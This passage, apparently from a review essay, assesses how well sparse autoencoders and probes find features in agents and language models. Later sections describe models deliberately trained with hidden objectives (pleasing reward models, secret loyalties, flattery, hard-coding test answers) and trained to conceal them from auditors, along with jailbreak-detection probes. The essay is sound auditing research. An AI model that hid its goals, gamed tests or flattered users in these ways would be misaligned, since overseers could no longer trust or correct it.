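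A probe's direction can also depend on arbitrary settings. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes for truth with different penalties on large weights. All had a training accuracy of at least 98 per cent, but the 30 latents that mattered most to the probe with the strongest penalty included only about four of the 30 that mattered most to the probe with no penalty. The supervised dictionary is a better standard than a probe because it has been shown to control the model, and because comparing an autoencoder with it tests the effects of the autoencoder's edits.

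It still relies on the researcher's choice of attributes. The toy mouse has h = c·u, where c is the turn towards the corner, but a researcher might choose g, the turn towards the cheese, as the attribute. In the original mazes, c and g agree 90 per cent of the time, so c averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 when the cheese is on the right. The supposed cheese vector is therefore 0.8u, although the network represents nothing about cheese. Editing the cheese attribute from right to left subtracts 1.6u, which changes c from 1 to −0.6 and reverses the mouse's turn, as the researcher expected.

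The comparison with real activations reveals the mistake if the researcher can move only the cheese. Activations copied from a maze where only the cheese has moved would leave the mouse's turn unchanged, because the corner is still in the same place. Averaging worked for Makelov and colleagues because the attributes in their task were independent, but they recommend computing the vectors by regression in most cases. Regression could separate the cheese from the corner only if the researcher lists both as attributes.

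The method also gives each attribute value a vector of fixed length, which suits names better than quantities such as the distance to a target. It needs a task with a fixed template and a prior account of what matters to the calculation. Mazes fit a fixed template well, but for most agents nobody has traced the calculation as Wang and colleagues did for the names.

### Probes on 113 datasets

Autoencoders can also be judged by whether they help with a practical task. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They recorded activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text and passed them through a sparse autoencoder. For each task, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples,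 and trained a logistic regression on them.

They compared these probes with five methods that used the original activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

To avoid choosing the best method in hindsight, they selected the method with the highest validation score for each task. They then compared test scores with and without autoencoder probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this procedure selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes lowered the average test score slightly.

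Kantamneni and colleagues expected autoencoders to do better in harder conditions. If latents correspond to concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should need less data and be less easily misled. They tested four such conditions:

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result with autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unequal classes | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | No average improvement |
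| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels corrupted | No average improvement over logistic regression |
| Changed texts | Eight tasks with, for example, another language or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

These results remove one indirect argument for autoencoders, since concept-like latents should have helped at least when data was scarce. The latents may still match the model's features, though. Logistic regression on the original activations can use everything in the layer, including whatever the autoencoder drops, and the model may not have a feature for "appeared on a front page".

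### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a task closer to safety work. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests, including some with jailbreaks, which are text added to get past a model's refusal. The training set had 4,046 examples. Another 3,850 examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

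An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on both kinds of data, with an AUC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. A single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents together fit it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

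The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's full reconstruction, so the probe was not limited to a few latents. Its AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The autoencoder had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar data. The same comparison would be easy to run on a maze agent, and given this result, it would be worth using altered mazes as well as ordinary ones.

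It is unclear why the latents did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would struggle. The autoencoder may also have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these causes. They gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority, partly because other groups had found similar results, but they don't consider autoencoders useless.

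### Autoencoders as a tool for discovery

One reply to these results is that autoencoders are meant to discover features nobody anticipated, and tests with known labels don't measure how well they do that. In the toy maze, for example, probing for cheese would never lead a researcher to look for the corner.

In the DeepMind project, the autoencoder helped the researchers discover a flaw in the training data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers corrected such differences before the main experiments, which presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison understates what the autoencoder contributed.

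However, Kantamneni and colleagues obtained similar insights without an autoencoder, by inspecting the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest. Smith and colleagues point out that the question-mark latent revealed a flaw in the dataset but little about the model.

The reply seems right about what classification tests can measure, but it doesn't remove the need for validation. Once someone has named a discovered feature, they can label examples of it, train a probe and test it by intervention. The autoencoder then contributes a list of candidate features, and the list's value depends on how many of them the network uses. Being able to describe a latent is good evidence only if random autoencoders rarely produce latents that are as easy to describe.

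### Autoencoders with random parts

In the first of two tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and trained four types of autoencoder on them with matching settings. When all features were equally common, three types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, recovered 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features.

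When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. This suggests that, in an agent, an autoencoder could miss a target that is rarely relevant.

For the second test, they trained autoencoders on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and restricted some of them in one of three ways:

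- With a frozen decoder, each latent keeps a random direction, and training determines only when it is active.
- With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a random pattern, and training determines only its threshold and direction.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, directions may change but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

The table gives average scores for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents, trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B:

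| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In the editing test, the experimenter copies selected latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the country and success at preserving the other facts. Korznikov and colleagues also had one language model describe latents and another use the descriptions to predict which texts activate them. The predictions were 90 per cent accurate for the fully trained autoencoder and 88 per cent for the soft-frozen one.

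Fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than Korznikov and colleagues' baselines in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons across models, layers and types of restriction. The remaining comparisons don't establish equality, because each autoencoder had only three training runs. Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, citing 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and neither baseline matches on everything.

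Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing tasks. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.22 above that, and the frozen decoder scored 0.19 above it. This is the most damaging result, though the frozen decoder's score probably reflects luck, since among 73,728 latents a few will correlate with almost any concept. On the editing test, an edit that does nothing also averages 0.5, because it scores 0 for changing the fact and 1 for preserving the others. The fully trained autoencoder clearly beat that with 0.720, but the frozen decoder barely did, with 0.554. In a later layer of the same model, even the fully trained autoencoder scored only 0.512, so the test could hardly distinguish between methods there.

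The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point r can have the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6v

where training can choose any direction v at right angles to r. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting point. But nearly every latent can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature of its choice, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen autoencoder may therefore score well because it has learned a good deal. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31, its editing score was 0.681.

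Makelov and colleagues had earlier found that a frozen decoder did much worse than a trained one on the two-name task. One likely reason is that their test allowed only a few changes to the latents, whereas the editing benchmark learns which of all the latents to copy. But in the preprint they also found that autoencoders with frozen decoders, when trained on task data, did about as well as ordinary autoencoders trained on general text. So the choice of training data can matter as much as whether the decoder's directions are learned.

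Running the same control on the Heist agent would take little compute. Chance matches should be rarer with 128 latents per position than with 73,728. But if enough latents are active, even 128 random directions can reconstruct 32 channels almost exactly, so the near-perfect reconstructions reported for that agent might still be possible with a frozen decoder.

### Benchmarks that reward less training

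A random autoencoder's apparent performance depends on the quality of the benchmark. Chanin (2026) examined six of the measures in SAEBench, the usual test suite, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He checked whether each measure gave the same autoencoder the same score when run twice, whether scores rose during training and, where possible, whether they followed the true quality of autoencoders on artificial data with known features.

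Two measures, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed. The first starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on data where all doctors are men, then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The second trains a probe for each of several classes, removes the latents that matter most to one probe, and measures how much more that probe's performance drops than the others'.

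When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training progressed, which would imply that training makes autoencoders worse. With ten latents, the standard setting, the first score still fell for two of the four autoencoders. On artificial data, the first score was negatively correlated with true quality when the test removed many latents. The second score was very noisy at some settings. With 50 latents, it averaged 0.094, and two single scores had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable.

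The other measures worked better but could rarely separate similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each and computed 34 scores. Only seven scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure, but Korznikov and colleagues showed with artificial data that it can look good even when an autoencoder has found almost none of the true features.

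The most reliable of the other measures was a form of probing that used the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. With one-latent probes, scores had to differ by only 0.004 to be told apart, compared with 0.035 for the usual five-dataset version. Korznikov and colleagues used the five-dataset version and found a gap of 0.029 between the frozen decoder and the trained autoencoder, which is below the 0.035 threshold. That threshold is only a rough guide because it comes from single evaluations of a different autoencoder. Still, the two may appear equal partly because the benchmark is too imprecise, and repeating the comparison on the 113 datasets would be a fairer test.

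The problem also affects vision models. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that standard measures for autoencoders on vision models did not correlate with each other or with a score for how well people could understand the latents. They had checked that score in a user study.

### What a probe reads and what changes the answer

Even a reliable benchmark doesn't show which latents affect a particular behaviour. To find out, Tiwari and colleagues used the two rankings described earlier, by alignment with a truth probe and by the sensitivity of the model's answer. For a latent i with direction d_i and strength f_i, these are

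alignment = |w · d_i|

sensitivity = average of |∂M / ∂f_i|

Here w is the probe's direction and M is the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". To remove a set of latents, they subtracted the sum of f_i d_i from the activations and let the model continue. They counted changed answers and measured the change in the probe's score as a fraction of its original value. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

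| Sixteen latents removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The latents most aligned with the probe changed its score about three times as much as those high on both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that such latents are mainly readouts for the probe and have little effect on behaviour. They also say that effects on the probe and on behaviour are inversely related, but this holds only for some rows, because the set in the first row had the largest effect on both.

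The most aligned latents also made up 13.9 per cent of the activations' length, against 5.7 per cent for the latents high on both rankings. Weak activity therefore can't fully explain why the most aligned latents had little effect on the answers. Some of them may push the answer in opposite directions and cancel out. Something similar happened with longer lists of latents high on both rankings. Removing 96 changed 31 per cent of answers, but removing 126 changed only 10 per cent.

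The difference is also smaller on new data. The researchers chose latents using half of the statements and tested the effect of removing them on the other half. Removing latents that were high on both rankings changed 12.2 per cent of answers, compared with 8.5 per cent for latents high only on alignment.

The results show that alignment with this probe is a poor guide to which of the removed vectors affect the model's answers. This holds whether or not the autoencoder's latents are real features, because each removal subtracts a specific vector and tests whether the answers change. The claim that the model *uses* particular features also assumes that the autoencoder divides the activations the way the model does.

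A second probe shows how that assumption can fail. It uses activations from Qwen3-8B to detect code that passes visible tests by hard-coding the answers. The autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26 per cent of the probe's margin, and the rest lay in the reconstruction error. Removing the aligned latents reversed about a third of the probe's decisions on the reconstruction but almost none on the original activations. Tiwari and colleagues therefore drew no causal conclusions from this case.

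For the truth probe, they report that the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original activations. A high average doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder preserves any particular direction, but removing just 16 latents moved the probe's score on the original activations by 40 per cent, so the autoencoder captures a substantial part of the information this probe uses.

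Random directions might also reproduce the weak overlap between the two rankings. If g is the gradient of M with respect to the activations, a latent's sensitivity is the average of |g · d_i|. Both rankings depend on how closely d_i lines up with a fixed or nearly fixed direction, w in one case and g in the other. Unless w and g are at right angles, random latents that rank highly on one will tend to rank highly on the other, so the overlap will exceed chance. Repeating the experiment with a frozen decoder would show whether the trained latents matter. If random directions separated the probe's readout from the model's behaviour equally well, the result would reflect the angle between w and g and provide little evidence about the model's features.

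## Tasks with a known rule and models with a planted goal

In the language-model tests, researchers had to find a standard for judging autoencoders after the model had learned its features. They can also fix part of the answer beforehand by setting a task that an agent can solve only by working out a hidden rule, comparing activations with the variables of a known learning algorithm, or training a model to have a particular goal and asking other people to find it. Like the board in chess and Othello, each of these gives them something to check a method's output against, but none shows how the network encodes the answer.

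Without such a check, people judge features by eye. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie trained an autoencoder on the last hidden layer of an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man. One latent was active when the player moved left along the bottom of the screen, and it pushed the agent towards continuing left or turning up. This description fits both the frames where the latent was active and its effect on the agent's move. But nobody has a list of the features this agent should have, so finding a readable latent doesn't show how many others the autoencoder missed.

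### An agent that has to infer a hidden rule

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent sees a board of nine coloured shapes and puts them one at a time into four buckets. The game accepts or rejects each move according to a rule that the agent never sees. In each episode, one of two rules applies:

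| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

Colour and position make no difference. The bucket for each shape differs between the two rules, so the response to a single move that fits one of them reveals which rule applies.

The agent is a six-layer transformer whose input contains the current board and up to eight earlier rounds. It learned first by imitating a script's successful moves and then by reinforcement learning. The researchers froze its weights before recording the episodes they analysed, so it could adapt within an episode only by using the history in its input.

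The agent often starts as if rule 2 applied and switches if the game rejects the move. In one episode under rule 1, it put a triangle in bucket 2. The game rejected the move, and the agent then put a triangle in bucket 3 and continued with rule 1. An agent that used this strategy perfectly would make one mistake every two episodes, or one for every 18 objects. Tan and colleagues give example episodes but do not report how often the agent followed the strategy.

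They trained an autoencoder on the activations at the points where the agent chooses an object and a bucket. Its loss had three terms:

L = ‖ĥ − h‖² + β Σ|z_j| + α‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, where z is the strengths of the latents. In the third term, G is a linear function that uses the latents to predict ℓ, the agent's scores for its possible actions. Training therefore favours latents that predict what the agent will do, so the method is not purely unsupervised, even though no person supplied labels.

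This affects the evaluation because the researchers scored the latents against eight concepts that all describe the agent's choice, namely the four shapes it can pick up and the four buckets it can use. For each concept, they selected every latent whose precision reached a threshold. Recall was the share of decisions involving the concept in which at least one selected latent was active.

| Concepts | Average recall over all thresholds | Recall at threshold 0.8 | Precision of the selected group at 0.8 |
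|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Buckets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 |

The perfect recall for buckets is less impressive than it looks. The action scores include a score for each bucket, so the third term directly encourages latents that encode the bucket. It does not directly encourage latents that encode shape, because the agent selects an object by its coordinates. Retraining the autoencoder with α = 0 would show how much this term contributes.

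As a group, the latents selected for a bucket are also wrong about half the time, although each is right at least 80 per cent of the time. This can happen if they are active on the same correct decisions but on different wrong ones. If ten latents are all active on the same eight correct decisions, and each is also active on two wrong decisions that no other latent shares, each has a precision of 0.8, but their precision as a group is 8/28, or 0.29. Karvonen and colleagues combined group precision and recall into an F1 score for chess. Doing the same here reverses the order of the two kinds of concept, with about 0.75 for shapes and 0.68 for buckets. The study also has no random-network baseline.

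None of the eight concepts is the rule itself, and high scores on all of them would not show that the network represents it. Suppose the activations encoded only the chosen shape and the chosen bucket, each in its own direction. A linear probe for the rule would then compute

score = a_shape + b_bucket

and predict rule 1 when the score is positive. The four correct moves under rule 1 use every shape once and every bucket once, and so do the four correct moves under rule 2. The two sets of scores therefore have the same total, so they cannot be all positive for one rule and all negative for the other. A linear probe that always identified the rule would show that the network had done more than store the two parts of its move. The best point to test this is after the first response from the game but before the agent picks its next object, when the activations are less likely to contain a finished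 move.

Some single latents relate more closely to the rule. One is most active when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1 at the start of an episode. This move succeeds about half the time, as expected for an opening guess. But the latent may encode the move without encoding the hypothesis behind it.

Tan and colleagues report no interventions, although a known rule would allow unusually precise predictions about their effects. If a researcher changed the represented rule from 1 to 2, the agent should switch from the bucket specified by rule 1 to the one specified by rule 2 for each of the four shapes. An edit that merely disturbed the agent would be very unlikely to produce all four changes.

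### Latents that track prediction errors

The known quantity can also be a variable in a learning algorithm. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for such a variable in the language model Llama 3 70B. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. After each step, it computes the error in that estimate:

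δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ discounts later rewards. The learner then adds a fraction α of the error to Q(s, a).

In one task, choosing left or right led to an "apple" or an "orange" state with no reward, and a second choice earned points and ended the episode. Suppose a learner values "left" at 4, chooses it, and reaches a state whose best action it values at 6. With γ = 0.99, the error is 0 + 0.99 × 6 − 4 = 1.94, so the estimate for "left" should rise even though the learner has earned no points yet. With α = 0.1, it rises to 4.194. If the second choice then earns 9 points instead of the expected 6, the error is 3.

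Llama received earlier choices and points as text and did better than chance without any change to its weights. Demircan and colleagues trained an autoencoder on each of the model's 80 blocks and looked for latents whose strength correlated with δ. They also used a grid task, where Llama predicted the moves of separate Q-learning agents. A third task had no rewards, and Llama predicted the next word in a random walk on a graph. In this task, δ measures errors in the expected number of future visits to each node.

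| Task | Source of the values of δ | Correlation with δ | Effect of setting the latents to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices | Q-learning model fitted to Llama's choices | 0.58 for the best latent | Fewer points, and choices less like Q-learning |
| Grid | Q-learning agents whose moves Llama read | At least 0.75 for each of four latents | Worse predictions of the agents' moves |
| Graph | Temporal-difference model of the same sequence | 0.60 on average for the best latents | Accuracy fell from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent |

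The fall in the graph task is large, because every node has four neighbours, so even a perfect predictor would be right only 25 per cent of the time.

In the first two tasks, the researchers also set the latents least correlated with δ to zero, which had little effect. This control shows that replacing activations with reconstructions did not cause the damage. But it is a weak test of whether δ in particular matters, because only a few dozen latents were active in each autoencoder, and the least correlated ones may hardly ever have fired. A better test would be to remove an equally active latent that tracks something else, such as the last reward.

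The researchers also multiplied the latent's strength by −10, which weakened the correlations with Q and δ in later blocks. An ordinary latent is never negative, so this edit may have produced activations that no real input would cause.

### What labels from a fitted model can show

Unlike the position of a chess piece, which is a fact about the game, the value of δ depends on the learning model used to calculate it. In the two-choice task, the researchers fitted that model to Llama's behaviour. Many algorithms can produce similar choices, so a good fit does not show that Llama computes the model's variables.

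The fit was also modest. The Q-learning model's total log-loss was 2,729, against 2,864 for a myopic model that uses only the immediate reward (γ = 0). If these totals cover the 4,600 choices that Llama made for itself, the two models typically gave the chosen action probabilities of about 55 and 54 per cent. The difference is statistically clear, but neither model predicts individual choices much better than a coin flip.

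The two models also compute the same error on the second choice if they share a learning rate, because no later state follows and the error for both is δ = r − Q(s, a). Their errors differ only on the first choice, where a myopic learner that starts from zero keeps a value estimate of zero and has no error. A latent could therefore correlate well with the Q-learning error mainly because it tracks the error on the second choice. Correlations for the first choice alone would better distinguish the two models.

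Demircan and colleagues also averaged δ over the last four steps in this task. They chose four because it fitted both the behaviour and the representations well, so the correlation of 0.58 is partly a result of searching for a good label. Choosing the number of steps from behaviour alone, or from half of the experiments, would remove the problem.

Labels of this kind are best used to compare a proposed model with its rivals. At a reviewer's suggestion, the researchers tested a look-up model that repeats the action taken in the same state during the best episode so far. In the original grid, where every episode began on the same square, its predictions were very similar to Llama's. In a larger grid with random starting squares, the look-up model's accuracy fell to around chance, while Llama still predicted the agents' moves. The latents also correlated more strongly with Q-values than with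 look-up values, especially in the larger grid.

The rivals were less decisive in the graph task. Latents there correlated more strongly with expected future visits (0.62) than with the probabilities of the next step (0.49). But if T is the matrix of those probabilities, the expected visits are

M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

A model could therefore count transitions and calculate M without computing a temporal-difference error. The correlations with δ itself are better evidence, because the correlation with the alternative signal, the surprise at each transition, was only 0.18.

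Replications in Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B found similar correlations, but both models were worse than Llama at the two-choice task, and Q-learning predicted their behaviour less well. Latents that resemble δ can evidently exist in a model that does not act much like a Q-learner, so the case that Llama uses such latents depends on the interventions. The reported replications did not repeat those interventions.

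### A hidden objective and a blind audit

Researchers can plant a known goal in a model through training. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to please the reward models that score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

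Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques used in this audit. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams identifying the objective by inspecting which latents were active. Other techniques in the audit needed only the model's text. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's, which may reveal things it learned to hide only when answering as the assistant. Another technique removes the chat format and lets the model continue plain text.

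The audit shows that people can recover a planted objective with a toolkit that includes autoencoders, but the teams might have succeeded through the other techniques. Measuring what the autoencoders added requires running the same search with and without them, and human investigators cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

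The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. A tool that generated many plain-text openings for the model to continue raised this to 58.0 per cent. Autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in particular cases. In one set of runs on opposition to AI regulation, they raised successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, but the plain-text tool reached 15 in 16 on the same model.

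A run can fail even when the autoencoder has captured the behaviour. One model hard-coded the answers to programming tests, and its active latents included one for the input and output formats of programming problems. The agent saw this latent but still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The benchmark tests the latents, their descriptions and the agent together, so it is the right measure of practical usefulness but a poor measure of what the latents encode. Scoring the latents directly on inputs with and without the planted behaviour would separate the two.

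Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier, since up to nine can be wrong without penalty. A useful baseline would be to let the agent investigate the original Llama model and count how often its guesses match one of the 14 behaviours anyway.

### The same behaviour planted in different ways

Networks trained for the same goal can encode it differently. Two mice could learn to follow the cheese, with one network storing the correct turn along a single direction and the other storing it as a product of two variables, like disc colour in the Othello example. A linear probe would find the turn in the first network and miss it in the second. Training may also fail to produce the intended goal, as the corner-seeking mouse showed, so researchers have to confirm the behaviour before using the planted goal as a standard.

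Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the planting method matters. They trained 61 small language models to have one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Some methods trained models on example conversations and others on documents describing the habit. The most realistic method mixed the habit into a stage of the model's original training.

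Interpretability methods worked much better on some models than on others with the same habit. One method, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It was right in 41.1 per cent of cases on average for the directly trained models, but in only about 11 per cent for those that acquired the habit during the realistic training stage. For student models that had learned the habit from another trained model's outputs, it was right in 16.3 per cent of cases. Repeating the training for one habit with the data in a different order made little difference, so random variation probably does not explain the gaps.

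These comparisons exclude autoencoders because Szablewski and colleagues found little valid signal from them and left them out of the main results. The ranking of training methods differed across habits and base models. A result from one planted model is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both behave the same way.

### Whether planted goals are easier to find

The main reason to expect planted goals to be easier to detect is that researchers usually add them to a finished model by training it on a narrow set of examples. Minder and colleagues found that the average difference between the activations of the altered and original models often revealed the planted behaviour, and that mixing unrelated examples into the training data weakened this trace. Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing did not consistently weaken it, but their results for realistic training and student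 models support the concern that planted goals are easier to detect.

The strongest results in their study generally came from methods that had access to the original model for comparison. An agent trained from scratch has no version that is identical except for its goal. Earlier saved versions are only a partial substitute, because the agent learns its skills and its goal together.

But planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) note in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that narrow training can damage a model's other abilities. They re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the logit lens, which converts activations in the middle of a network into the words they would predict. The lens revealed more about the planted habit in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61).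 The cause is uncertain with only 19 models and three habits, but the result is a reason not to assume that planted goals are always easy to find.

Wang and colleagues propose to limit the damage by averaging the weights of the altered model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_altered

The planted behaviour disappears at q = 0 and has its full strength at q = 1. Varying q would also allow a controlled test of autoencoders. If the planted feature has size a and shrinks roughly in proportion to q, an autoencoder with sparsity penalty λ should miss it once qa falls to about λ/2, while a probe may still detect it. A researcher could then measure how weak a planted feature can become before each method misses it.

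Designers can avoid the uncertainty about encoding by building the goal into the network. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a short talk at FAR.AI, Garriga-Alonso (2023) described toy models with embedded rewards, built to test whether probes could find those rewards. He said it was "very easy" to find how these models planned, but that he had come to think them unrealistic and had turned to a network trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban. The talk gave no measurements, but it illustrates that the more of the encoding the designer fixes, the less the test resembles searching a network shaped by training.

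Easy cases are still useful for showing where a method fails. If a method can't find a reward that a designer wrote into a toy network, there is little reason to trust it to find an unknown one. Success on the toy network is only a minimum requirement. The weak results for autoencoders in both studies of planted behaviours therefore count against current ways of using them, even if those behaviours are easier to find than natural ones.

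Nobody can yet measure how large the difference is, because that would require a collection of unplanned goals that researchers had identified by other means. The maze agent's attraction to the corner, which was evident from its behaviour, is one of the few candidates. One agent is not enough, but researchers could train many agents with similar accidental goals, identify those goals from behaviour, and give only the networks to the people testing the methods.
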